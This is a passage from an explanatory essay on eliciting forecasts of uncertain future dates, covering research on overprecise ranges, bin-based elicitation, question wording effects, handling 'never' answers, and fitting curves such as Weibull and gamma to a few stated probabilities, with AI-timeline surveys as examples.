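*The naïve intuitive statistician* (Juslin, Winman and Hansson, 2007) proposes that people's ranges are too narrow because they can keep only a few relevant cases in mind and treat this small sample as if it showed the full variety of cases. This causes a larger error when they produce a range than when they judge one they are given.

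Suppose an assessor remembers four comparable technologies, which took 8, 15, 22 and 35 years to arrive. Asked for a range that almost certainly contains the waiting time for a fifth, she says 8 to 35 years, because that covers everything she remembers. But if the fifth technology comes from the same population as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the five places when all of them are ranked from fastest to slowest. It falls outside her range if it is the fastest or the slowest, so the range has only a 3 in 5 chance of containing it. With n remembered cases, the chance is

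(n − 1) / (n + 1)

She would need to remember 19 cases before the span of her memories deserved 90% confidence.

Now suppose an interviewer asks her how likely the waiting time is to be between 10 and 25 years. Two of her four cases fall in that range, so she says 50%. With so few cases, this could be far off, though another assessor who remembers four different cases might be just as far off in the other direction. The average over many assessors would be right. But if they used the same memories to produce ranges, those ranges would be too narrow on average.

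Winman, Hansson and Juslin had already built a procedure on this difference in 2004. The interviewer picks a target probability, such as 80%, and shows the assessor a range around some value, which can be her own guess, someone else's or a random number. She says how likely the range is to contain the answer. If her probability is below the target, she sees a wider range next, and if it is above, a narrower one. This repeats until her probability matches the target. The imaginary assessor would give about 47% to the years 2036–2056, 59% to 2036–2066 and 80% to 2031–2076, where the procedure would stop. She ends up with the range she stated at the beginning because she is coherent. Real participants' final ranges were less overprecise than the ones they produced directly.

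However, when the participants went back to stating ranges directly, their ranges were as narrow as before. The procedure improved their answers only while they were using it. That may not matter to an interviewer who only wants a usable forecast, but it means using the procedure for every question.

### Letting assessors choose their own confidence

An assessor can also judge a range she produced herself. In *Reducing overconfidence in the interval judgments of experts*, Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) asked experts for the lowest realistic value, the highest realistic value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two limits. The experts set the limits first and then chose the confidence, whereas an ordinary question fixes the confidence at 80% and requires matching limits.

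To compare experts, an analyst converts all the ranges to the same level of confidence. Suppose the imaginary assessor gives 2034 and 2062 as her limits, 2046 as her best guess and 60% as her confidence. Multiplying each limit's distance from the best guess by 80/60 gives an 80% range of 2030 to 2067. Her own 80% range ends in 2076, so the calculation cuts nine years off the late end. The error arises because the calculation treats confidence as proportional to distance from the best guess, whereas her curve flattens out in later decades.

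In studies with epidemiologists, ecologists and other specialists, Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found that 80% ranges obtained with the four questions contained the true value about 68% of the time. That is 12 points of overconfidence, much less than in most earlier research. The sampling explanation doesn't fully account for the improvement, because an assessor who makes a range from four remembered cases will find all four inside it when she checks. The benefit may come instead from not having to aim for a percentage that means little to her.

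In More-Or-Less Elicitation (MOLE), a method developed by Welsh and Begg, a computer repeatedly shows the assessor two values and asks which is closer to the truth, instead of asking her for the limits of a range. Suppose it shows her 2040 and 2070. If she is certain that the event will come closer to 2040, the program can drop all years after 2055, but if she has doubts, it keeps them. Her final range contains every year she has not ruled out. People find comparisons easier than estimates, and seeing many values makes them less likely to anchor on one. In Welsh and Begg's experiments, MOLE reduced overconfidence compared with asking for values directly. Part of this effect is built into the method, because years that the assessor would not have thought of when asked directly stay in the range unless she rejects them.

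### Spreading probability over the whole range

Haran and colleagues' remedy is SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates), an interval-weight question whose bins cover every possible answer. Its purpose is to make people consider values they would not otherwise have thought of.

To compare the bins with ordinary ranges, Haran and colleagues turned each set of answers into a 90% range. They started with the most likely bin, added neighbouring bins as long as the total didn't exceed 90%, and then added as much of the next bin as they needed to reach 90%. This method uses as few bins as possible, which makes the comparison stricter but can give odd results for dates. It gives an 80% range from 2026 to 2066 for the chips that the imaginary assessor placed in the previous section. That range leaves out nothing at the early end and 20% at the late end, whereas her own 80% range leaves out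 10% at each end.

Haran and colleagues compared the formats in three experiments:

| 90% ranges for | Direct range | Separate limits | Bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh: hit rate | 74% | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Pittsburgh: average width | 24°F | 33°F | 32°F |
| Temperature in Washington: hit rate | 29% | – | 74% |
| Election years of US presidents: hit rate | 54% | – | 77% |
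| Election years of US presidents: average width | 18 years | – | 36 years |

In Pittsburgh, the bins almost eliminated overprecision. They also did better than separate limits, even though the average widths were nearly equal. The averages are a little misleading, because eight people gave separate limits so extreme that they raised that method's average. Their ranges were far wider than necessary, while other people's were still too narrow.

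The experiment in Washington tested whether the choice of bins matters. Participants saw a scale that covered either 100°F or 200°F, divided into either 10 or 20 bins, plus an open bin at each end. All four versions had higher hit rates than direct ranges, though only 24 people gave direct ranges. When the bins were narrower, people used about six instead of four, which was not enough to keep their ranges as wide.

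The scales may have helped, however. Both were centred on 34.5°F, and the actual temperatures were between 31°F and 40°F. People who were unsure and filled in the middle of the scale would have been right. Forecasters of a distant event can't count on this, because nobody knows where to centre the scale.

The experiment on presidents is the closest to a forecast of dates. In it, 334 people estimated when each of 16 US presidents was first elected. The bins were the ten decades from 1900 to 1999, and direct ranges had to stay within the same century. This experiment is also more convincing because the correct years were spread across the whole scale, so a habit of choosing the middle would not have helped much. Using bins still raised the hit rate by 23 percentage points, though it remained well below 90%.

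The midpoints of the ranges from the bins were not significantly closer to the truth in any of the three experiments. People did not know more about temperatures or presidents after filling in the bins, so if the method helped them, it was by getting them to express their uncertainty better.

Haran and colleagues thought that using bins had also changed how people think. Direct ranges averaged 16 years wide among participants who gave them first, and 21 years among those who had already used bins for other presidents. If so, bins would have an advantage over Winman, Hansson and Juslin's procedure, whose effect disappeared when the format changed.

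### Are people less confident after using bins?

Hu and Simmons (2022), in *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the bins create some of this improvement artificially. A person who sees ten empty bins may feel obliged to put something in most of them, even if she thinks some of the values are impossible. This would widen the range calculated from her answers without making her any less confident.

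Ten preregistered studies measured everyone's confidence in the same way. In a typical study, participants predicted how many points a team would score in an upcoming American football game. Some filled in bins, some gave a 90% range, and the rest did neither. All of them then rated their confidence in their prediction from 1 to 9 and stated the chance that it was within 5 points of the actual score. In one study, they could also bet a 20-cent bonus on being that close. If bins made people less overconfident, those who had used them should have given lower ratings and probabilities and made fewer bets.

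People who filled in bins usually became slightly more confident in their predictions. In two studies of basketball games, filling in bins raised the stated chance of being within 5 points by about 5 percentage points compared with not filling them in. Predictions of other people's preferences, such as pizza or pasta, gave similar results in most studies, although one found no effect. Making the prediction before or after filling in the bins made no difference. The extra confidence was unjustified, because people were already overconfident without the bins. In one football study, they gave their predictions a 61% chance of being within 5 points, but only 38% were.

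Hu and Simmons also tested which part of the bin task raised confidence. In the basketball studies, some participants only ticked the bins that could contain the right answer, and this had no significant effect on confidence. Confidence rose only when people assigned probabilities to the bins. Most people gave over half the total to the three bins closest to their prediction, and seeing that may have convinced them that their prediction was right.

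These results seem to contradict the SPIES experiments because the two teams measured different things. Haran and colleagues tested whether a range calculated from all the bins contained the truth, while Hu and Simmons measured how much people trusted their best guess. When Hu and Simmons also calculated 90% ranges from the bins, they usually found, as Haran and colleagues had, that these were wider than the ranges people stated directly.

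A respondent can become more confident on one measure and less confident on the other. Suppose he guesses 2046 and gives 2041–2051 as his 90% range, but gives only a 60% chance that the event will happen within five years of his guess. These answers contradict each other, since both are about the same ten years. He then fills in bins, putting 65% on those years and spreading the other 35% over the rest of the scale. His 90% range is now much wider than ten years, so Haran and colleagues would count him as less overprecise. But if he also raises his stated chance of being within five years from 60% to 65%, Hu and Simmons would count him as more confident.

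There is also some evidence that people assign probability to bins they don't think are possible. In the two basketball studies, some participants ticked the possible bins first and assigned probabilities on the next page. More than 60% of them gave probability to bins they had not ticked. Some may have been correcting an oversight on a second look, and others may have felt that they were supposed to use more bins. Hu and Simmons also tried and failed to replicate the finding that using bins widens the ranges people later state directly. Without that result, there is little reason to think that SPIES changes how people think.

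Which measure matters more depends on the purpose of the forecast. A hospital that plans its encryption around an expert's distribution needs an accurate probability for an early date, however sure the expert feels of his median. Even if he put 5% on the next few years only because the bin looked empty, that may still be closer to the truth than the zero he had in mind. But an expert who uses his own forecast to make a decision may act on his confidence in his best guess, and filling in bins could make that decision worse.

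Hu and Simmons tested members of the public on subjects where people tend to put most of the probability close to their guess. They suggest that bins could lower confidence on subjects where people spread the probability more evenly. A distant date could be such a subject, since a person who gives 10% or 20% to each of several decades is unlikely to feel certain that her median is right.

### Arguing and betting against one's own range

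Interviewers often challenge a range after the assessor has stated it. Ferretti and colleagues tested two common challenges on their students in Turin. Each student first gave the lowest and highest values they considered possible, and points in between. Some then had to say whether they could think of any reason the true value might lie beyond either limit. If they could, they had to move that limit outwards.

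The other students considered a bet on each limit, in which they would receive €1 if the truth was within the limit and pay €100 if it was beyond it. If the truth has probability p of being beyond the limit, the bet is worth (1 − p) − 100p euros on average, which is positive only if p is below 1/101, or about 1%. Students who refused the bet were less certain than they had claimed, and had to move the limit.

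Students changed either limit in only about a third of cases. Thinking of reasons led to more changes than betting did, but neither method noticeably reduced the number of misses. Even with a €100 prize for the most accurate student, the 90% ranges missed half the time. Both methods probably helped little because they rely on what the student already believes. Someone who is wrongly certain that the truth lies within his limits will accept the bet and won't think of any reason to move them.

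Half of the students gave probabilities for fixed values instead of values for fixed probabilities. Calibration had been better with this format in earlier experiments, but here it reduced the misses only slightly, and the difference could have been due to chance. Ferretti and colleagues point out that the fixed values lay between limits that the students had set themselves, and if those limits were too close together, so were the values between them. The researchers suggest that the interviewer should set the limits, as in SPIES, although respondents might then take them as a hint about the answer.

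The students also had to say whether they would rather bet on the truth being above or below their median. A true median makes both bets equally attractive, but in about half of cases they preferred one side and usually moved the median in that direction. Among those who had stated a median directly, the median moved closer to the truth in 59% of these cases and further away in 32%. Where the median had been calculated from their probabilities, it moved closer about as often as it moved away. For the imaginary assessor, the question would be whether she would rather bet on "by 2046" or "after 2046, or never". Answering takes a few seconds and could reveal that 2046 was only the first year she thought of, but it won't widen her range.

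### Knowing that one does not know

People may be overprecise because they don't realise how little they know. Soll and colleagues tested another possibility, that people do realise it but don't know how to include it in their answers. They distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Commuting times in Philadelphia vary from person to person, so even someone with perfect statistics can't be sure how long a randomly chosen commuter's journey takes. Most people don't have those statistics, so they are also unsure how long a typical journey takes. Their distribution for a randomly chosen commuter should therefore be wider than the real distribution of commuting times.

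The same reasoning applies to dates. Suppose that the waiting time for a certain kind of technology varies with a standard deviation of 10 years, and that the assessor knows this but is unsure of the average, also with a standard deviation of 10 years. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve and are independent, the total standard deviation is

√(10² + 10²) ≈ 14 years

Her 80% range should extend about 18 years on each side of her median. If she considers only the variation between technologies, it will extend about 13 years on each side and contain the actual date about 64% of the time.

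In Soll and colleagues' first experiment, 594 people assigned probabilities to bins for commuting times, education, house prices, incomes and temperatures in American cities. The researchers measured how concentrated each distribution was with an index that is 0 if all bins have equal probability and 1 if a single bin has all of it. People's distributions averaged 0.44, close to the 0.40 of the real distributions. But because people often favoured the wrong bins, their distributions should have averaged only 0.24 to be calibrated. Using bins had eliminated overprecision in Pittsburgh, but here people's stated confidence was still about 10 percentage points too high overall.

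Telling some participants the true median beforehand made them more accurate, but their distributions were no narrower than those of people who had to guess it. In a second experiment, with 672 people, Soll and colleagues told some participants the most common category for three questions and then stopped telling them. Although the loss of information was obvious, these participants did not spread their probability more widely.

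The third experiment showed where people go wrong. Some of the 960 participants estimated what share of people were in the most common of five categories, "whichever category that happens to be". Others had to pick the category they thought was most common and estimate the chance that a random person was in it. That chance should be lower, because they might have picked the wrong category. For example, if the most common category contains 40% of people, the other categories average 15%, and someone is 70% sure of having picked correctly, the chance is

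0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 15% = 32.5%

If someone thinks the most common category contains 40% of people, her estimate for the category she picked can't exceed 40%, however sure she is of her choice. Participants gave nearly the same average for both questions, 42% for the most common category and 41% for the one they had picked, but the categories they picked actually contained only 28% of people.

These averages hide a difference between people who were sure of their choice and people who were not. Soll and colleagues asked some participants how confident they were that they had identified the most common category. Those who were "not at all confident" gave their chosen category a probability 14 points lower than equally unsure participants gave the most common one. They were right to go lower, and they were well calibrated. But among people who were "extremely confident", the probability for the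 chosen category was 15 points higher, when even certainty would justify only an equal probability. They seem to have averaged the share of people in the category with their confidence in having picked it. In the example above, averaging 40% and 70% gives 55%.

If this is right, telling assessors to be humble won't be enough, as Alpert and Raiffa's plea suggests. An interviewer could instead ask about the two uncertainties separately. The assessor would first say how much the date would vary if she knew how long such technologies usually take, and then how unsure she is of that usual time. The interviewer or a computer would then combine the two answers, since people find this difficult. Soll and colleagues did not test this method, and their questions were about existing populations, not future events.

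### When a wider range is a better one

A method that always makes ranges wider will raise the hit rate even if it adds no knowledge. An assessor could get a hit rate of 100% by answering "between now and the end of time". A fair comparison therefore has to penalise both width and misses, which a standard scoring rule for ranges does. If l and u are the lower and upper limits and α is the probability left outside the range, then

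penalty = (u − l) + (2/α) × (number of years by which the true date falls outside)

For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so the penalty is 1 point for each year of width and 20 points for each year by which the range misses. Moving the upper limit one year later adds 1 point for certain and removes 20 points if the event happens after the new limit. The move lowers the expected penalty only if the chance of this is more than 5%. The assessor therefore minimizes her expected penalty by reporting her true 5% and 95% quantiles, which makes this a proper scoring rule.

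A rough calculation suggests that the wider ranges for the presidents were an improvement by this standard. Using bins made the ranges 18 years wider on average, which adds 18 points to the penalty. If half of that width was added at each end, the 23% of answers still outside would be 9 years closer to the range, which reduces the penalty by 0.23 × 9 × 20, or about 41 points per question. The newly included answers reduce it further. The participants' direct ranges were so narrow that almost any method of widening them would have helped.

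The same treatment would hurt an assessor who was already calibrated. If the imaginary assessor's 80% range is right, moving its end from 2076 to 2077 loses 1 point and gains back about 1 point on average, because a miss now loses 10 points per year and there is a 10% chance that the event comes later or never. Each further year loses more points than it gains.

Widening a range unnecessarily can also lead to bad decisions. The second assessor described at the beginning, who gave the event a 1% chance by 2031, was right not to pay $1 million for protection against a $20 million loss. Suppose an interviewer shows him a bin for 2026–2031 and he puts 6% in it because 1% looks too small. His expected loss by 2031 rises from $0.2 million to $1.2 million, so he buys the protection. If he had been overprecise, the bin may have prevented a costly mistake, but if his 1% was sound, he has paid five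 times what the protection was worth. Only his record on earlier questions could show whether he was overprecise.

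## Wording about deadlines and "never"

Changing a single word in the question can move a forecast by years, even when the format stays the same. If an interviewer asks the imaginary assessor how likely the event is "by 2040", she should answer about one in three. If he asks how likely it is "in 2040", she should answer about 3%, because the question now covers one year instead of fourteen. If he asks for the most likely year, a literal reader gives the mode, which on her smooth curve falls in the mid-2030s, about ten years before her median.

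"By 2040" also leaves open whether 2040 itself counts, a difference of about 3 percentage points in her case. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) avoids this ambiguity by describing events with phrases such as "by January, 2040" and "before the end of 2014".

### Dates and durations

In 2026, "in 20 years" and "in 2046" are literally the same answer. In *Anchoring on the "Here" and "Now" in Time and Distance Judgments*, LeBoeuf and Shafir compared questions like "How many days until...?" with "On what date...?" When the length of the wait was uncertain, people who counted days gave consistently shorter estimates than people who named a date. LeBoeuf and Shafir suggest that people who count start from today, add one unit at a time and stop too soon.

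*Nailing down the perceptual explanation of the Date/Delay Effect in temporal discounting* (Bröder and Krauß, 2026) reports two online experiments, with 140 and 80 participants, on how long a stated period seems. Participants had to decide quickly which of two periods was shorter or longer, when one was given as an end date and the other as a number of days. The periods given as end dates seemed shorter. This fits the earlier result, since someone with a certain wait in mind would have to name a later date for it to feel as long.

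However, *Temporal Frames of Life Expectancy* (Faro, Tetik and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern: "34 more years" feels shorter than "until the age of 84". The two results may not conflict, because an age is not a calendar date and 84 may bring old age to mind. Still, they make it risky to adjust a forecast by a fixed number of years to account for its wording. A designer can print both versions, as in "by 2046 (20 years from now)", so that everyone at least sees the same question.

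Durations cause a further problem when organisers repeat a survey. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked for probabilities 10, 25 and 50 years ahead, which meant 2026, 2041 and 2066. The same words in 2026 would refer to 2036, 2051 and 2076. If respondents gave 50% for "within 25 years" both times, the answers would look stable, but the median date would have moved from 2041 to 2051.

### Asking "by" and asking "when"

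"How likely is it by 2046?" and "When will it happen?" should lead to the same median. The closest experiments concern a different event, the respondent's own death. In *Life Expectancy as a Constructed Belief*, Payne, Sagara and colleagues (2013) asked people for their chances of either living to various ages or dying by them. A person who gives a 70% chance of living to 75 should give a 30% chance of dying by then. But across three studies with 2,300 respondents, estimated life expectancy was 7 to 9 years longer when the questions were about living.

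*Die-by framing both lengthens and shortens life* (Comerford and Robinson, 2017) compared probability questions with questions that asked for a single age, using answers from 417 adults in the UK. Some gave the probability that they would "live to" or "die by" the ages of 65, 75, 85 and 95, and the researchers fitted a curve to find the age by which each person had a 50% chance of having died. Others named a single age that they would "live to" or "die by". The "die by" wording shortened life expectancy by about seven years when people gave probabilities, but lengthened it by three when they named a single age. A second study, of a representative sample of Britons, confirmed the result for single ages, with averages of 83.5 for "die by" and 81.7 for "live to". Comerford and Robinson could not explain why the effect reversed.

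With the "die by" wording, people who were asked for probabilities gave answers that implied a life expectancy nine years shorter than people who named an age. For "live to", the same figures imply almost no difference. The gap therefore comes from asking for the probability that the event happens by a certain time, which is how interviewers ask fixed-year questions about technology. The comparison is imperfect because a person's single best guess need not be a median, and because death is certain and unpleasant to think about. But it gives a reason to expect fixed-year questions to produce earlier dates than asking "when".

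One possible cause is a bias in how people use the percentage scale. Comerford and Robinson give the example of someone who states every probability 5 points too high. If the imaginary assessor did this, she would say that the event has a 50% chance of happening by about 2044, when her true probability is 45%. Asked for the chance that the event has *not* happened, she would say 50% for about 2049, when her true probability that it has happened is 55%. The change of wording would move her median by five years without any change in her beliefs. Payne and colleagues also found evidence for another cause, that a question about one outcome makes people think of reasons for that outcome.

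People may also choose round numbers that don't match their beliefs. In Comerford and Robinson's first study, 18 people were 100% sure of living to 65, but only three gave a 0% chance of dying by then. In the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running American survey, 23% of those who answered in 2006 gave themselves a 50% chance of living to 75. When interviewers asked what they meant, only 37% of this group said that dying before 75 and dying after it were equally likely. Treating every 50% as a median would therefore have been wrong for most of them.

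The "die by" wording also made people's answers less coherent. Of the 220 people who gave probabilities, 28 gave themselves a better chance of being alive at an older age than at a younger one, and 24 of those 28 had seen "die by". Comerford and Robinson recommend developing a method that produces a distribution without asking for percentages. Eyting and Schmidt's method, in which people make guesses under unequal penalties, would do this, though it has its own difficulties with distant dates.

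### Turning the question around

An interviewer can also specify an amount of time and ask how much work will get done in it, instead of asking how long a task will take. Past research had found that people underestimate how long large tasks take and often overestimate how long small ones take. Halkjelsvik, Jørgensen and Teigen (2011), in *To Read Two Pages, I Need 5 Minutes*, asked how much work people could complete in a given time and found the opposite pattern. In the paper's full title, the speaker needs five minutes to read two pages but promises to read four if given five minutes. According to a British Psychological Society digest, in both cases people judge small amounts of work or time as disproportionately large.

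If this also applies to probability, people will give an event too high a chance within five years and too low a chance within fifty, because they will fit too much probability into a short period that seems longer than it is. This is only an analogy, since reading pages is a familiar task and nobody has practice at waiting for a new technology.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes two questions of this kind about the length of software task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with 80% success. That length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. Asked how long it would be by the end of the year, the median expert said 3.4 hours. Asked when it would reach 8 hours, the median expert gave a 50% chance of 2030 or earlier. But at a steady rate of doubling, growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight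 months would lead to 8 hours by about September 2027. The experts may have expected progress to slow down, or the two questions may have made them think differently, and we can't tell which from the medians alone.

### When a longer deadline makes no difference

An event that could happen at any time is more likely to happen by a later deadline, but how much more likely depends on the hazard. On the imaginary assessor's curve, extending the deadline from 5 to 10 years more than doubles the probability. Extending it from 20 to 40 years can't do the same, because the probability is already 50% at 20 years.

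Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who ran large forecasting tournaments for a US intelligence research agency, tested whether forecasters pay attention to the deadline. In early 2012, their group asked some forecasters how likely the Assad regime in Syria was to fall within three months, and asked others the same question for six months. Regular forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. Superforecasters, the group's name for the most accurate 2% of participants each year, gave 15% and 24%.

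The hazard formula shows how strange the first pair of answers is. A 40% chance that the regime falls within three months means a 60% chance that it survives them. A six-month probability of 41% leaves only 1 point for the second three months, so the risk, given survival, would drop from 40% to 1/60, or less than 2%, for no stated reason. For the superforecasters, it would drop from 15% to 9/85, or about 11%, which is plausible for a regime that has just survived three months of civil war.

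Nobody answered both versions, so the superforecasters couldn't have adjusted one answer to fit the other. The Syrian question was an extreme case. On other questions, the regular forecasters did respond to the deadline, though less than they should have. On the Syrian question, they probably weighed the arguments for and against the regime's fall, found them about equal, and never considered how much time it had to fall. Mellers and colleagues call the missing skill scope sensitivity, which means keeping probabilities calibrated across different periods, regions and quantities. They list it among the skills superforecasters acquired.

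In surveys about distant events, the organiser's choice of deadline can therefore determine the result. Suppose one group gives a 40% chance by 2036 and a similar group gives 41% by 2046. An analyst who assumes a constant hazard would calculate a median of about 2040 from the first answer and 2052 from the second. The twelve-year difference would come entirely from the deadline.

The usual remedy is to ask each person about several deadlines. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analyses risks that geopolitical forecasters judged over 5, 10 and 25 years. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) contains instructions to estimate a company's chance of bankruptcy over one, two and five years, even if only one of these matters. It also suggests that someone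 who gives 40% for twelve months might give 10% for three months. This is reasonable, since a constant hazard would give 1 − 0.6^(1/4), or 12%.

Showing deadlines side by side makes them hard to ignore but doesn't guarantee a better forecast. A respondent who sees three deadlines knows the probabilities should rise with later dates, and can space them out neatly without having any idea of the hazard.

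### Feasible, available and in use

A technology can be feasible for years before anyone uses it. Grace and colleagues asked when 32 AI milestones would become feasible. They also asked about full automation of labor, which they defined as the point when, for any occupation, machines "could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply. Under a literal reading, full automation could arrive while most people still have jobs. The survey didn't compare these wordings with "in use", so its results can't show whether respondents distinguished feasibility from use.

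A technology can't come into use before it is feasible, so the probability that it is in use by a given year can't exceed the probability that it is feasible by then. If the imaginary assessor's median of 2046 refers to feasibility and she is sure that adoption would take ten years, her median for use is 2056. Her probability of "never" may also be higher for use, because high costs, laws or a lack of interest can permanently keep a feasible technology off the market. The hospital worried about its encryption needs to know when an attacker will have a code-breaking machine, which could be long after engineers could first have built one.

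"Commercially available" is a middle option. The Forecasting Research Institute uses this wording in a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that allows the system to cost up to five times as much to run as equivalent human labor. At that price, many employers would have little reason to buy it, so AGI could meet this definition and still be rare.

### How "never" disappears

A question that asks only "In which year will it happen?" does not let an assessor answer "never". Suppose she gives an event a 40% chance of ever happening and thinks that, if it does, it is as likely to come by 2040 as later. Her probability for 2040 is 20%, and her curve never reaches 50%, so she has no median. She can leave the answer blank, enter a very distant year such as 3000, or assume without saying so that the event will happen and write 2040. An analyst who takes 2040 as her median will think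 she gives the event a 50% chance by then, when she actually gives it 20%.

Letting people write "never" and then dropping those answers makes the median too early. If 30 out of 100 people write "never", the median of the other 70 answers is a year by which only 35 of the 100 expect the event.

Fixed-year questions allow for "never" in principle, but poor instructions can still confuse respondents. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, asked some respondents for the probability of an event by a certain year. The instructions defined 0% as certainty that something is not the case or "will never occur". For a question with a deadline, 0% should only mean "not by then". A literal reader who is sure that the event won't happen by the first deadline but expects it later would have no correct answer for that deadline.

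### Asking whether, then when

*Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) notes that many events worth forecasting have no scheduled date, and that survival analysis deals with both whether such events occur and when. An interviewer can ask about the two separately. He first chooses a distant horizon H and asks for p, the probability that the event happens before it. Then he asks the assessor to suppose that it does, and elicits a distribution G(t) for the date. For any year t up to the horizon, the full distribution is

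F(t) = p × G(t)

The event has probability q of happening by the year at which G(t) reaches q/p. The median is therefore the year at which G(t) = 0.5/p. If p is below 50%, G(t) would have to exceed 1, so there is no median before the horizon.

With 2076 as the horizon, the imaginary assessor would answer 90% to the first question. Her G(t) reaches 0.5/0.9, or 56%, in 2046, so her median is still 2046. She would still need to answer a separate question to split the other 10% between "later" and "never".

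The Forecasting Research Institute used the two-step method in April and May 2026, in a survey of its standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It first asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, within the cost limit mentioned above. The median expert said 80%. The second question was when this would happen if it does, and the experts' answers were 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives the following:

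| Year | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median is the date when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the values for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them puts the median near 2057. The heading above these results in the institute's post mentions "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", so someone who reads only the heading will place the overall median about seven years too early. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall probability by 2047 is 40%.

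Multiplying a group's medians only illustrates the method, because the result can differ from what the typical panelist believes. Suppose three panelists give 50%, 80% and 95% for the first question and, if the event happens, 50%, 40% and 90% that it happens by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the panelists' overall probabilities are 25%, 32% and about 86%, with a median of 32%. An organiser should therefore multiply each person's answers before combining them. Showing the panelists their results would also help, since someone who sees that her answers imply a median of 2057 may want to change one of them.

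The forecast also depends on when panelists agree that AGI exists, which may not be when it first exists. They might want years of evidence before accepting that a system outperforms strong professionals in every occupation, or a new system might impress them so much that they agree too early. Read literally, the forecast even depends on whether the panel will still exist in the 2090s, though presumably few respondents considered this. A footnote in the post instead describes the date as the first year in which a commercial AI system outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no mention of agreement. A careful respondent could give a different year for each version.

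## From a few answers to a complete curve

The imaginary assessor's three answers allow any probability from 10% to 50% for 2036, and any from 50% to 90% for 2066. A fitted curve gives a single probability for each year, but only by adding assumptions she never stated.

### What a fitted curve adds

An exponential curve assumes that the hazard is the same at all times. If t is the number of years from 2026 and λ is the hazard, the curve is

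F(t) = 1 − exp(−λt)

λ must be ln 2 / 20, or 0.0347, to give her median of 20 years. The curve then reaches 10% after ln(1/0.9) / 0.0347 = 3 years and 90% after ln(10) / 0.0347 = 66 years. She said 5 and 50. A different λ would bring one of these closer to her answer but would move the median away from 20, because the curve has only one number to adjust.

Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* describes a model that starts from the same assumption, treating each calendar year as a trial at building AGI with a constant probability of success. That probability is unknown, so the model estimates it from the years that have passed without AGI. If 1% and 10% a year are equally likely at the start, the chance for the first year is 5.5%. After 20 years without success, 1% has become much more plausible, and the chance for the next year is only 2.2%. Because the imaginary assessor's hazard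 rises with time, this model's falling hazard would fit her even worse than the plain exponential curve.

A Weibull curve has a second adjustable number, the shape k, besides a scale s measured in years:

F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/s)^k]

With k = 1 it is an exponential curve, and with k above 1 the hazard rises. Two numbers are enough to pass through two of her answers. To use the outer ones, rearrange the formula:

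(t/s)^k = ln[1 / (1 − F)]

The right-hand side is 0.105 at 5 years, where F is 10%, and 2.303 at 50 years, where F is 90%. Dividing the second equation by the first removes s:

(50/5)^k = 2.303 / 0.105 = 21.85

So k is the base-10 logarithm of 21.85, or 1.34. Putting this back into the equation for 50 years gives 50/s = 2.303^(1/1.34) = 1.86, so s is 26.8 years. The median of this curve is

26.8 × (ln 2)^(1/1.34) = 20.4 years

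The calculation did not use her answer of 20, so the close match is some evidence that the Weibull fits her beliefs. Earlier sections used this smooth curve to fill in the figures between her answers.

Other curves go through the same outer answers. A log-normal curve, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of waiting times, has its median at the geometric mean of 5 and 50 years, about 16 years. An analyst could also join her three points with straight lines, starting from 0% today.

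| By | Her answer | Exponential | Weibull | Log-normal | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | – | 3.4% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 2031 | 10% | 16% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2036 | – | 29% | 23% | 31% | 23% |
| 2046 | 50% | 50% | 49% | 60% | 50% |
| 2066 | – | 75% | 82% | 85% | 77% |
| 2076 | 90% | 82% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2126 | – | 97% | 99.7% | 98% | – |

The largest relative differences are in the tails, where she gave no answers. On the Weibull curve or the straight lines, the event has more than a 1% chance of happening by 2027, so the next year's protection against a $20 million loss would be worth over $200,000 to her, compared with only about $20,000 on the log-normal curve.

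All the smooth curves in the table also approach 100%, so they leave no probability for "never". If she gives 4% to "never", the analyst can fit a Weibull curve to the other 96% and multiply it by 0.96. The conditional curve must then pass through 0.10/0.96 = 10.4% at 5 years and 0.90/0.96 = 93.75% at 50, which gives a shape of 1.40 and a scale of 24.2 years. The overall median becomes 19.4 years, about as far below her stated 20 as the first fit was above it. The analyst therefore can't tell from her median whether her last 10% includes any "never".

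### When the curve can't reach every answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Half answered fixed-probability questions, for 10%, 50% and 90%, and half answered fixed-year questions. Years and probabilities can't be averaged together, so to combine the two halves, Grace, Stewart and colleagues fitted a complete gamma curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

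Like the Weibull, the gamma curve has two parameters, shape and scale, so it can pass through two points but will pass through a third only by chance. The imaginary assessor's answers happen to lie close to a simple curve, but some people's don't. Someone might give 10% within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 150, perhaps because he expects either early success or a very long delay. A gamma curve through his first two answers reaches 90% after about 18 years.

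The analyst must therefore decide which misses matter most, and the rule for this is called a loss function. Grace and colleagues chose the curve with the smallest squared errors. If p is a stated probability and q is the curve's probability at the same date, the loss is

sum of (p − q)²

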